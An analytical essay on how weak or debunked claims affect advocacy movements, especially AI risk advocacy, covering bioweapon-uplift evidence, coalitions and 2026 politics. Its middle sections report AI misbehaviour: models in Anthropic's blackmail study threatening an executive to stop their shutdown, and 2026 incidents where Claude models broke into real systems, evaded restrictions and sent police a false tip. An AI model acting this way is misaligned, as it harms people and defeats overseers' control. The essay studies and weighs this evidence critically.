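Most of these judgments come from the safety reports that Anthropic publishes with its models. In its report *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic called its decision about the higher threshold "much less clear" than before and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It was less worried about the weaker Claude Sonnet 5. It thought, but wasn't certain, that this model would give only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons.

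Amodei's forecast therefore looks better than it did in 2023, at least by his own company's account. Anthropic had reasons to lean either way, because a correct warning makes it look farsighted but a model that seems too dangerous is harder to sell. Outsiders have begun to examine its decisions. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* assessed the public evidence for Anthropic's September 2026 decision that the model fell below the higher threshold. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

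The evidence that AI help with bioweapons is dangerous is now much stronger for experts than for novices, although the 2023 warnings were mostly about novices. Nobody seems to have repeated Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with 2026 models, which are far more capable than the ones they tested.

### A weak claim about a changing technology

Warnings that AI could help people make bioweapons are harder to test than Séralini's claim about GM maize, which researchers could settle by feeding the same maize to more rats. Chatbots change so quickly that companies had replaced the models in Hong and colleagues' trial by the time the results came out, and a weak result for GPT-4 can't refute a warning about its successors.

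This makes it easy for advocates to put off a failed prediction until the next model. Vaccine critics similarly shifted their blame from MMR to mercury and then to aluminum. But AI models' measured abilities in biology kept rising, while each new claim about vaccines failed when tested. Advocates can guard against this problem by stating in advance what would make a model dangerous. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* takes this approach. Its author estimates that open models would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, but only once they could significantly help amateurs. Most of that figure comes from a small added chance of a pandemic like Covid, which the author thinks killed around 30 million people. An added chance of one in 300 each year would give an average of 100,000 deaths a year.

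The classroom exercise was a poor reason to believe the warning, even though the warning later gained support. Several commenters under *Propaganda or Science* made a better argument at the time. Models were improving at nearly everything, so a model good enough to help cure cancer would probably be good enough to help a terrorist too. That argument didn't depend on the classroom exercise or a hackathon, and it didn't imply that the chatbots of 2023 were dangerous.

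### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic first described the blackmail in its May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, calls it one of the report's most entertaining details and says he wasn't surprised that it attracted so much media attention. In June, Anthropic published a longer study of 16 models from several companies.

The researchers gave each model a job at an invented company, where it could read and send email. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Nobody told the model to use the affair. In 96 percent of runs, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him unless he canceled the shutdown. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so equally often, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did in 80 percent of runs.

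Journalists usually mentioned that the company was fictional but described the model's behavior in dramatic terms. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) called the study a wake-up call for developers. According to *Key lessons from Anthropic's 'agentic misalignment' study*, the AI faced "an existential threat" and "chose to act against its operators". The researchers had designed the situation to leave the model few other options. A reader who took 96 percent as the rate to expect in an office would mistake a worst case for a forecast, as many people did with the climate scenario RCP8.5.

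### Lessons from a chimp

In July 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, criticized this kind of study. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compared research on AI "scheming", meaning the secret pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee named Washoe delighted researchers by signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it.

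Summerfield and colleagues thought that AI researchers also relied too much on striking anecdotes. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him about being blind. They pointed out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

They also wanted better controls, and suggested testing whether models behave the same way when the scenario is harmless. For example, a model told to recommend one dessert might sometimes recommend another after learning that it is better, and nobody would find that frightening. A model that wavers between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down may be doing the same thing, and seem sinister only because of the scenario.

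Summerfield and colleagues objected that the blackmail study's scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The study showed that models can produce blackmail, but not how often they would in ordinary use. A model can play many characters, just as an actor can play a gangster without wanting to hurt anyone. Still, Summerfield and colleagues wrote that they wanted better research because they took the risks seriously.

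The Anthropic researchers don't seem to have published a direct reply, but their original report addressed some of these points. They acknowledged that the scenario was artificial and that they knew of no similar case in real use. They wanted to find out how models might fail before companies gave them more freedom. They also ran a control in which the model faced neither a shutdown nor a conflict with the company's goals, and the blackmail almost disappeared. That partly answers the complaint about controls, since it shows that the models were responding to the threat or the conflict.

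In another test, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent when it concluded that it was being tested. This suggests that the model wasn't simply playing along with an obvious fiction. But a model's written reasoning may not show what caused its behavior, and the result doesn't show how often an AI assistant in a real office would threaten anyone.

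### The incidents of 2026

A year later, companies began to report harmful actions by AI models outside fictional settings. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

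In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. When Claude met a restriction, it usually found a way around the restriction instead of stopping. According to Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through a website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

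These incidents confirm a broad version of the warning, that capable models sometimes do harmful things nobody asked for while trying to complete a task. They also weaken the reassurance that a model in an experiment is only playing a role. Claude had been told that the systems it attacked were simulated, but they were real. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

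However, Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents are better evidence of recklessness than of scheming. None of the models was trying to save itself, as far as the company's account shows, and nobody was blackmailed. Anthropic also found no attempt at concealment in those four cases, though that finding does not cover a separate incident reported by British government testers. A few incidents don't show how often models behave this way, so the complaint about anecdotes still applies. A campaigner who cites them as proof that AI will fight to stay switched on would be making another weak argument.

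### Who held the overstatement against the researchers

Some people did lose trust over the bioweapons papers, and they blamed the funder as well as the researchers. 1a3orn pointed out that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, had given money to most of the groups that were citing one another, and suspected that it had paid for research that would support a ban on open models. Commenters who worked for its grantees replied that it rarely told them what to study. When someone shared the essay on a forum for effective altruists, under the title *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism*, one commenter thought the charge against Open Philanthropy mattered far more than the scientific dispute, and wrote that if it was true, the funder didn't deserve the movement's support.

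These critics were reading forums where people already took AI risk seriously, which fits the prediction that a movement risks losing the trust of its friends. But a few comments don't show how many readers agreed. The professional damage also seems to have been small. OpenAI cited both 2023 papers as earlier work when it ran its own study, though it noted that they had left open whether chatbots gave any help beyond what the internet already offered. Transformer quotes a SecureBio researcher as an expert and reports that Anthropic used a SecureBio test to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6.

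The papers didn't lead to the restrictions that 1a3orn feared, either. One commenter thought it quite possible that the United States would ban open models more capable than GPT-4 within two years. In July 2024, the US Commerce Department advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them yet, because the evidence was insufficient. Better studies might not have changed that advice, since the controlled studies published that January had found little effect.

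The researchers were also lucky that AI kept improving. By the time most people heard about AI and biological weapons, they could read about models that outscored virologists, and few had any reason to look up a classroom exercise from 2023. If AI progress had stalled that year, critics would probably still be quoting the exercise.

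## What the cases share and where AI risk advocacy differs

In the seven cases, no debunking by itself clearly turned the public against a movement or reversed a policy. Most of the visible damage to the movements was among smaller audiences.

| Case | Claim | Borrowed? | Who debunked it | Movement's response | Public trust | Expert trust | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Fallout killed 400,000 infants; Chernobyl killed 985,000 people | Yes, from individual scientists | Tamplin, UN agencies, Monbiot | Leading speakers defended the figures | No visible loss | Scientists dismissed Sternglass | Germany still closed its reactors |
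| GM crops | GM maize gives rats tumors | Yes, from Séralini | EFSA, French academies, larger studies | Blamed Monsanto | No visible loss | Most experts rejected the study | EU kept its rules for years |
| Vaccines | Vaccines cause autism | By charities; central for vaccine critics | Deer, Danish researchers | Autism Speaks dropped it; critics blamed new ingredients | US belief in the claim rose | Nearly all lost | Kennedy took office, but a court blocked his schedule |
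| Climate | The worst-case scenario is the likely future | Yes, from researchers | Other researchers | Slow, partial correction | Perhaps a brief loss after the leaked emails; unmeasured for the scenario | Climate scientists stayed; many weathercasters doubted after the emails | Trump cited the scenario against climate rules |
| Data centers | One center would use 1,000 times a town's water | Yes, from Hao | Masley | Hao corrected it; AI risk groups had mostly avoided it | No visible loss | Not measured | Industry lost 40 of 41 local votes |
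| Message testing | No single claim; stress the harm that tests best | No | Nobody; Ng attacked the practice | Most groups still led with extinction | Not measured | Not measured | None visible |
| Bioweapons and blackmail | Chatbots help novices get pandemic viruses; models blackmail people | No, from researchers in or near the movement | 1a3orn, RAND, UK AI Security Institute | Some concessions and better studies | Not measured | Small loss | US left open models unrestricted in 2024 |

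### Five hypotheses

The cases lend little support to the common expectation that a debunking lowers public trust. Opposition to nuclear power, fear of GM food, belief that vaccines cause autism and opposition to data centers all grew after critics had discredited a famous claim. About one American in eight did report losing trust after the climate emails leaked, but the accusation of fraud behind that loss was false.

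The cases are decent evidence against a large loss of public trust but poor evidence against a small one, which polls could easily miss. Suppose 10 percent of the public hears about a debunking, and 30 percent of those people stop trusting the movement. Trust then falls by 3 points, but two polls of 1,000 people can differ by about 4 points by chance. Most of the polls also asked about the danger rather than the people warning of it, and someone can fear GM food without trusting Greenpeace.

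After the leaked emails, trust fell mainly among people who were already opposed. Conservatives who had followed the story were about nine times as likely as liberals to report losing trust. In the other cases, the people known to have lost trust were mostly supporters. Alison Singer left Autism Speaks over the vaccine claim, and the harshest readers of the bioweapons papers were on forums that took AI risk seriously. Trust in the CDC fell sharply among Democrats, its strongest supporters, after Kennedy took over and the agency adopted the autism claim.

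These results are compatible if people punish a movement only for errors they believe it made. A disputed accusation would then alienate mainly opponents, most of whom the movement had already lost, while an acknowledged error would drive away its friends. The evidence for this is thin, coming from one good survey, a few individuals and an agency that had changed much else at the same time.

The hypothesis that experts react more than the public to bad arguments has the best support. Scientists dismissed Sternglass, Séralini and Wakefield while public fear held steady or grew. But most of these scientists also doubted the movements' main claims, so the bad arguments may only have confirmed a low opinion. Critics of the worst-case climate scenario and the bioweapons papers shared the movements' main concerns, and they kept working on the problems while attacking the arguments. Experts' reactions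 are also easier to find because experts publish their objections.

The evidence about former members is weaker. Monbiot and Lynas had both changed their minds before the disputes that seem to explain the change, and only the departures from Autism Speaks clearly followed from the claim itself.

The vaccine case comes closest to a controlled test of whether borrowed claims do less harm than central ones, because some groups had borrowed the same claim that others were built on. Autism Speaks could drop the claim and remain the largest autism charity, but SafeMinds could not, because it existed to promote that claim. Kennedy, however, reached high office with the same claim at the center of his career. The IPCC had borrowed its false date for the melting of the Himalayan glaciers, and that error seems to have reduced public trust in it about as much as the emails reduced trust in climate scientists.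 The evidence moderately supports the idea that a borrowed claim is easier to give up, but there is little sign that audiences forgive it more readily.

In experiments, scientists who corrected their own errors lost less trust, at least when they promised to work differently. Among the real cases, Hao's book won a major award despite its error. But Greenpeace lost trust in Britain even though it apologized over the Brent Spar. Trump treated the climate modelers' revision as a confession. Séralini and Kennedy kept their followers without admitting any error.

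Experts seem to care more than the public does about whether people correct their errors. Sternglass, Séralini and Wakefield all stood by their claims and lost their standing with most scientists, while the biosecurity researchers who conceded points largely kept theirs. These cases offer moderate support at best, since the three who refused to concede had also made larger errors.

### What is different about AI risk advocacy

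Nobody can yet see whether people will lose control of advanced AI, so listeners have to rely more on the record of whoever is warning them. A bad argument should therefore do more damage. In the earlier updating example, one debunked claim lowered a listener's confidence in the source's next claim from 88 to 72 percent. If the listener also had independent evidence that was ten times as likely if the next claim were true as if it were false, their confidence would fall only from about 99 to 96 percent.

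Climate campaigners can cite temperature records. AI risk advocates had little comparable evidence until the break-ins of 2026, and even those didn't show that people will lose control of AI. AI risk advocacy differs from the older movements only in degree, because nobody can count most of Chernobyl's deaths either.

AI risk advocates have also depended on access to experts and officials. If experts react most strongly to bad arguments, this dependence also makes such arguments more damaging to the advocates. Some academics already think the debate is distorted. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) write that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate, which tends to highlight "extreme promises and threats". They surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether the debate reflected researchers' own opinions. Readers who share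 their suspicion will probably be quick to notice an inflated number.

This dependence has weakened as the movement has gained voters and money. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that political committees favoring AI safety or economic populism about AI spent $44.4 million on the midterms, while the industry's side spent $27.9 million. A movement with that backing can better survive the contempt of experts, as Kennedy did. But it would still need experts to write and enforce safety tests, and Kennedy's trouble with doctors and the courts shows what can happen without them.

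The facts about AI change within months. Old mistakes quickly lose their importance, as the 2023 classroom exercise did, but a careful group can also repeat a figure that was reasonable when the group learned it and is badly wrong a year later. The pace is also increasing. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed within a year. On balance, such rapid change probably makes overstating AI's abilities less damaging to the people who do it, as long as those abilities keep growing.

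Many of the AI risk movement's allies think AI is overrated, whereas the movement fears AI's power. The older movements rarely had this problem. A higher death toll from Chernobyl, if true, would have strengthened the whole case against nuclear power. But an AI risk group that borrowed the argument that chatbots are useless would undermine its own warning, even if nobody debunked the argument. Benford and Snow count consistency as part of what makes a movement credible, so borrowing such arguments should be more damaging when they conflict with the movement's own.

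It should reduce the harm from an ally's mistakes if outsiders can tell the groups apart. Gage separates six factions in AI politics, including AI Safety, AI Ethics and AI Populists, and complains that a widely used campaign finance tracker hides them by sorting political committees into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". A senator's aide who relies on the tracker could easily blame a campaigner against extinction risk for what a populist said about water.

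### The midterm elections

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that pro-safety political committees "won big" in the elections of November 2026. This suggests that weak arguments had not badly damaged the movement. The committees' main opponent was Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections) that started with more than $100 million from AI investors and OpenAI's president. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) found that it reported no new donations in the third quarter. Hashim reports that it then lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it had entered.

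Most Republicans that AI industry committees supported also lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, a pro-regulation group, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

Tomorrow Together, which supports candidates who want to regulate AI and data centers, won all six races in which it spent money. Another committee, Guardrails Alliance, opposed five candidates, and all five lost. These results are less impressive than they look, because Democrats did so well that year that the eleven opponents might have lost anyway. If each had a 90 percent chance of losing without the committees' spending, and the races were independent, all eleven would have lost 31 percent of the time. A national swing makes that outcome even more likely. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*,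 made a similar complaint about industry committees, which went undefeated in races they were always going to win.

Gage also classes both committees as AI Populists rather than AI Safety, so at least part of the credit for their victories belongs to the movement's allies, who care more about power, jobs and data centers than about extinction.

Poll results differ on how much AI mattered to voters, largely because pollsters asked in different ways. When the *New York Times* and Siena let people name their most important issue in their own words, fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centers (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). In an NBC exit poll that asked directly, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Both results can be true, since a voter may care about ten issues and name only one. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped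 the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger over data centers helped Democrats win, while Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

Before the election, industry groups accused safety groups of preparing to take credit for victories they hadn't caused. A safety group that told Congress it had won the election would be making a weak argument. The Center for AI Safety avoided this in its newsletter, where Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that AI's effect on the congressional results was unclear and that more voters cited other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

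### The bills before Congress

The bills are better evidence of how officials regard the movement's main case. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three proposals as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have advanced models tested and block dangerous ones:

- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
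- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast the abilities of their models grow.

All three address dangers that AI risk advocates have long stressed, so the disputes over water and bioweapons evidence evidently didn't stop lawmakers from taking up the subject. But lawmakers had other reasons to act, since models had broken into real companies and the heads of the major AI companies had asked for federal legislation in September.

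None of the bills has passed. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) first outlined the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Irwin and colleagues expect Democrats to divide over AI now that they have to govern.

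Opponents of AI risk campaigns have so far found it more useful to attack the campaigners' motives than their statistics. In September, Trump said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. David Sacks, an investor who has advised him on AI, told the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they were worried. Otherwise, he wrote, their request for regulation was a bid to capture the regulators or "an election-season psyop". *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes both men. Anti-nuclear campaigners seldom faced this kind of suspicion, because the owners of nuclear plants weren't issuing the same warnings.

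### Whom the public trusts on AI

Polls on trust in AI risk advocates are hard to find. The closest is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published that fall. Asked whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, people most often chose AI researchers at universities, followed by international bodies and AI researchers at nonprofits, while one in five trusted nobody. Some AI risk advocates are university or nonprofit researchers, but many are campaigners, and people may trust the two groups very differently.

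Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, found that 73 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In another September poll, which Hashim and colleagues cite, 60 percent of voters thought those executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". The polls covered slightly different groups, but together they suggest that roughly a third of Americans believe the warning without trusting the executives who give it.

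That is some evidence that listeners don't have to judge AI warnings by the speaker's record. People may believe an executive on this one subject because the warning seems to hurt the company's own business. The result may not apply to a campaigner who gains attention and donations from a warning.

A bad argument may also do less damage when people already distrust most sources, as seems to happen with politicians. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), Americans on balance trusted themselves, their families and their friends, and distrusted every other person or institution in the poll.

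The public also agrees with much of what the movement wants. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. But in the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent worried more about people using AI to do harm, and only 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting alone, a worry closer to the movement's central fear.

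Fear of AI also does not reliably lead people to trust those who warn about it. Bryson Gillette found that 30 percent of people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects, the group AI risk advocates would most expect to support them, trusted nobody for guidance on safety. That share was larger than among adults as a whole.

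## Rules for working with allies who use bad arguments

AI risk groups need allies to get any of the current bills through Congress, but many potential allies turned against AI because of water, electricity prices or jobs. Some of them repeat claims the groups know are false. AI risk advocates disagree about whether to correct such allies, work with them anyway or avoid popular campaigning altogether.

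### Masley's case for correcting false claims

Masley argues that people who warn of extinction have to be unusually careful, because people often use extreme beliefs as an excuse to break ordinary rules. If an advocate fears that AI will kill everyone and also spreads a false figure about its water use, a listener may suspect that the advocate is using the fear to justify deception or has stopped listening to objections.

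He also worries about public debate as a whole. He imagines someone in the 1930s who realizes that nuclear weapons are possible but can't be sure how to prevent a war. If this person wins supporters with tricks, people with other theories will use tricks too, and by the time the bomb arrives, everyone will be too attached to a side to change course. This argument applies even if nobody notices the tricks.

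False claims about waste may also convince people that AI is useless. Masley kept meeting people who had never tried a chatbot because they thought it was terrible for the environment, so they hadn't seen how quickly the models were improving. He considers that rapid improvement the easiest argument for taking the danger seriously. He wouldn't shun anyone who had believed the false statistics, but he objects to recruiting with them, partly because he thinks such statistics attract careless members.

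Masley's evidence is mostly personal experience. At one discussion, a panelist asked whether effective altruists were "just hopping on the AI bandwagon", although Masley had worried about AI since 2016. The question suggests that outsiders confuse AI risk advocates with newer critics, but not that false statistics caused the confusion. One of his readers wrote that they had come to like effective altruism more because effective altruists were honest, but found it hard to argue that public debate rewards honesty. Masley admits that he may hold these views partly because they reconcile his writing about data centers with his fears about AI.

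### Leicht's case against a mass movement

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, published the essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025, when several groups were trying to build such a movement. In it, he opposes popular campaigning on AI safety even if the campaigners say nothing false.

Leicht thinks AI safety is a poor fit for a mass movement because its demands have to keep changing. If campaigners had organized around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, their demand would already have been unworkable in 2025. Members of a popular movement often see a new demand as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but there is no similar way to measure reductions in the risk of extinction. He therefore expects more popular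 causes, such as hostility to technology companies, to take over.

A movement that safety funders create could also make real public support look artificial. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a bill. Leicht thinks senators did this because they believed the opposition to the ban was genuine, and that the ban's supporters could have dismissed that opposition if safety groups had organized it.

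Leicht also expects outsiders to judge careful organizations by the movement's worst members. Research on radical flanks suggests that moderates can benefit from extreme allies, but he argues that this works only if people can tell the two apart. A later incident supports his worry. In April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that the man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in Pause AI's public chat. The group condemned the attack, but the connection still made the news.

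Later evidence fits Leicht's argument about artificial support less well. Industry groups blamed China-linked accounts for the opposition to data centers, and Trump called it a conspiracy, but voters still rejected data centers in nearly every local ballot. Leicht could answer that he was worried about officials, who may care more than voters do about who funds a campaign.

He prefers groups that each represent one set of people on one subject. His model is Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. Such groups might also limit the damage from bad arguments, because artists campaigning on copyright have little reason to mention AI's water use.

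### The case for a broad coalition

Supporters of a broad coalition think AI safety advocates have already tried working through experts and officials, with poor results. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was one of the main successes of this approach, but, as Transformer notes, Trump rescinded it.

Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that the organized groups that turn up will shape the law. He thinks AI safety needs allies who bring voters to match the industry's money. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but wants to "take side roads to get to the destination" by talking to people about their children or a local data center. Akshyae Singh, who trains video creators to discuss AI safety, objects that the field leaves out many of the people AI affects most, including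 those in poorer countries.

These are good reasons to listen to other people's concerns, and none of them requires making a false claim. Working together is harder when the allies believe one. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that passionate people with a bad understanding of the situation would overwhelm such an alliance, and gave data center water use as an example.

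Some people would back a moratorium on data centers despite such doubts. The LessWrong post *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* argues for accepting parts of a moratorium to strengthen the opposition to AI and gain influence within it, though it doesn't defend a moratorium as good policy. Its hypothetical example is asking a county commissioner to add a clause against untested AI models to a data center ban. The clause might not survive in court, but it would get people thinking about what an untested model is.

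Socialists have split over a moratorium too. In Jacobin, *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* calls it the only leverage available for putting AI under democratic control, while *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) predicts that a moratorium would concentrate wealth further.

### How much a moratorium would slow AI

The case for tolerating bad arguments is stronger if the policy would greatly reduce the danger. Masley quotes an estimate by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, that a one-year ban on building data centers in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. The estimate assumes that companies don't build any of the blocked data centers elsewhere, so the real delay would be shorter. Masley's post doesn't show how Narayanan reached the figure, so anyone who repeats it should say that they can't check it.

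If progress depends only on how much new computing capacity the world adds in a year, a ban on 1 percent of that capacity would delay progress by roughly 1 percent of a year, or about 88 hours. The estimated delay of 5 to 10 hours therefore implies a ban on only about 0.1 percent.

That seems plausible for New York, which in July 2026 became the first state to impose a moratorium on data centers despite having almost none (Izaguirre 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*). The state paused environmental permits for up to a year for data centers that use at least 50 megawatts (Brookings, *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*).

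The estimate may be much too low for other states. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on promises to pause or slow construction, and that these states account for more than 40 percent of planned American capacity. If half of the world's new capacity were in the United States, a complete one-year ban in all three states could delay progress by about ten weeks under the same assumptions. The real delay would be shorter, because progress also comes from better methods, and companies have already started building much of the capacity planned for 2027.

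Companies would also move. Jamison (2026), in *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America's Data Centers*, expects them to choose less suitable states, pay more and wait longer for electricity. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, cites Singapore, which paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022. Construction continued elsewhere in the region, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

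Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill would be harder to avoid because it covers the whole country and restricts AI chip exports. An Asterisk reader called it the closest thing to a pause that anyone in office was offering. Purser agreed that it would slow AI at least slightly if it could pass, but didn't want to use American control over chips to impose labor and environmental rules on other countries. Masley thinks a national moratorium with strict export controls might be good policy. He expects state bans mainly to make existing AI slower and more expensive to use, because companies train the most advanced models at about a dozen sites and he knows of no ban that has affected any of them.

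Data center construction may slow for reasons other than a moratorium. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, cite an October forecast that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. If investors pull back, campaigners who credit a moratorium with the whole slowdown will be making another weak argument.

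### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

People can support the same policy for different reasons, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an "incompletely theorized agreement" in 1995. For example, people may agree to protect an endangered species because they value nature for its own sake, because the species keeps an ecosystem stable or because it might yield a medicine. Sunstein thought they are often right to leave the deeper disagreement alone, since they can act together without asking anyone to give up a basic belief.

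Opposition to data centers often works this way. Energy Central's *New York lawmakers propose a 3-year pause on new data centers* calls Sanders and Ron DeSantis, the conservative governor of Florida, "strange allies". DeSantis complained that the industry was raising energy bills "just so some chatbot can corrupt some 13 year old kid". Pause AI's American branch has a similar policy. Its organizing director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer that the group welcomes people who worry about AI for any reason, if they support its solutions.

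Sunstein's idea is a good defense of a coalition whose members have different values, but not of a factual error. Allies can leave open whether extinction matters more than a town's water supply, but if they put a number for a data center's water use in their letter, it has to be right.

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a less comfortable kind of coalition. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and this gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws. Bootleggers made money because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. It also helped the bootleggers that the laws usually banned selling alcohol but not drinking it.

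In 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI, casting people who sincerely fear it as the Baptists and AI executives who want regulation as the bootleggers. A data center moratorium could have bootleggers too. A company that already owned large data centers might profit if its rivals couldn't build any, although the industry has so far spent its money fighting restrictions. Homeowners who dislike any large building nearby could also use the fear of extinction as a respectable reason to oppose a data center.

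Yandle's example suggests checking who gets what they want from the text of a law. Purser complains that the Sanders bill would keep the moratorium in place until Congress had also dealt with electricity prices, subsidies and union labor. An AI risk group could use its warning to support such a bill, and its allies could then trade away the safety provisions.

### Six possible rules

**Never repeat a claim you think is false.** This rule rests mainly on a duty to be honest. Evidence that false claims damage a movement's credibility supports it only partly, because experts seem to punish such claims more than the public does. Groups that follow the rule give up the attention that a shocking number attracts, but AI risk groups can do without it because their main case has nothing to do with water use. A group that never checks its claims could still spread false ones without knowing it, so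 the rule should include basic checks on borrowed numbers.

**Groups should give their own reasons for a shared policy.** A group that supports a moratorium because it fears extinction should say so, even if its allies talk about water. This has a serious drawback, because extinction did worst in both message tests and some of the movement's allies find the subject alienating. Nobody has measured how much trust a group loses by hiding its reason. The rule is still justified because groups have a duty not to mislead and because officials tend to address the reasons they hear. New York's pause works through environmental permits, and the governor gave follow-up work to the state's environmental department, which doesn't test AI models. A group that had asked for the pause only on environmental grounds would have little basis for objecting that the state had overlooked extinction.

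**Correct allies privately first.** No experiment in the earlier sections compared private corrections with public ones, and Masley successfully challenged Hao's figure in a public post. The reasons to start privately are mostly courtesy and caution, since the ally may have a better source or the critic may be wrong, as Masley was about the acres of corn. But people keep hearing the false claim while the two sides talk, and secrecy can look bad afterward, as it did for the Atomic Energy Commission. Setting a short deadline before going public limits both problems.

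**A group should correct an ally publicly if the ally persists with a false claim.** People usually believe a false claim less after a correction, so a public one can help those the ally misled. It also gives the group a record to point to, as Hausfather and Peters had on RCP8.5. However, the ally may resent the correction, and opponents may use it to dismiss true claims too, as some conservatives dismissed concern about water after Hao's correction. The credibility benefit is plausible but unmeasured, so the stronger reason for the rule is the group's duty to its audience. That duty is strongest when the group shares a platform with the ally or its own supporters are repeating the claim. A small charity can't be responsible for correcting every stranger who repeats the bottle-of-water claim.

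**Withdraw your own errors promptly.** This rule has the best evidence of the six, mainly from experiments in which scientists gained credibility by promising to improve their methods. The drawback is that opponents will quote the admission, as they did with Greenpeace. There is little evidence about speed, because the experiments didn't compare quick corrections with slow ones. The reason to hurry is honesty, since more people rely on the error each day.

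**A group should leave an alliance that depends on a falsehood.** It can test for this by asking whether its ally would still want the policy if the claim were false. The activists in Cerrillos would still have wanted it, but SafeMinds would have lost much of its purpose without the vaccine claim. Singer's departure from Autism Speaks shows that someone can leave and keep working for the same cause, but it is only one case, and the main reason for the rule is honesty. A group that leaves also loses its influence over what the coalition does next, and that influence is McCoy's main reason for joining one.

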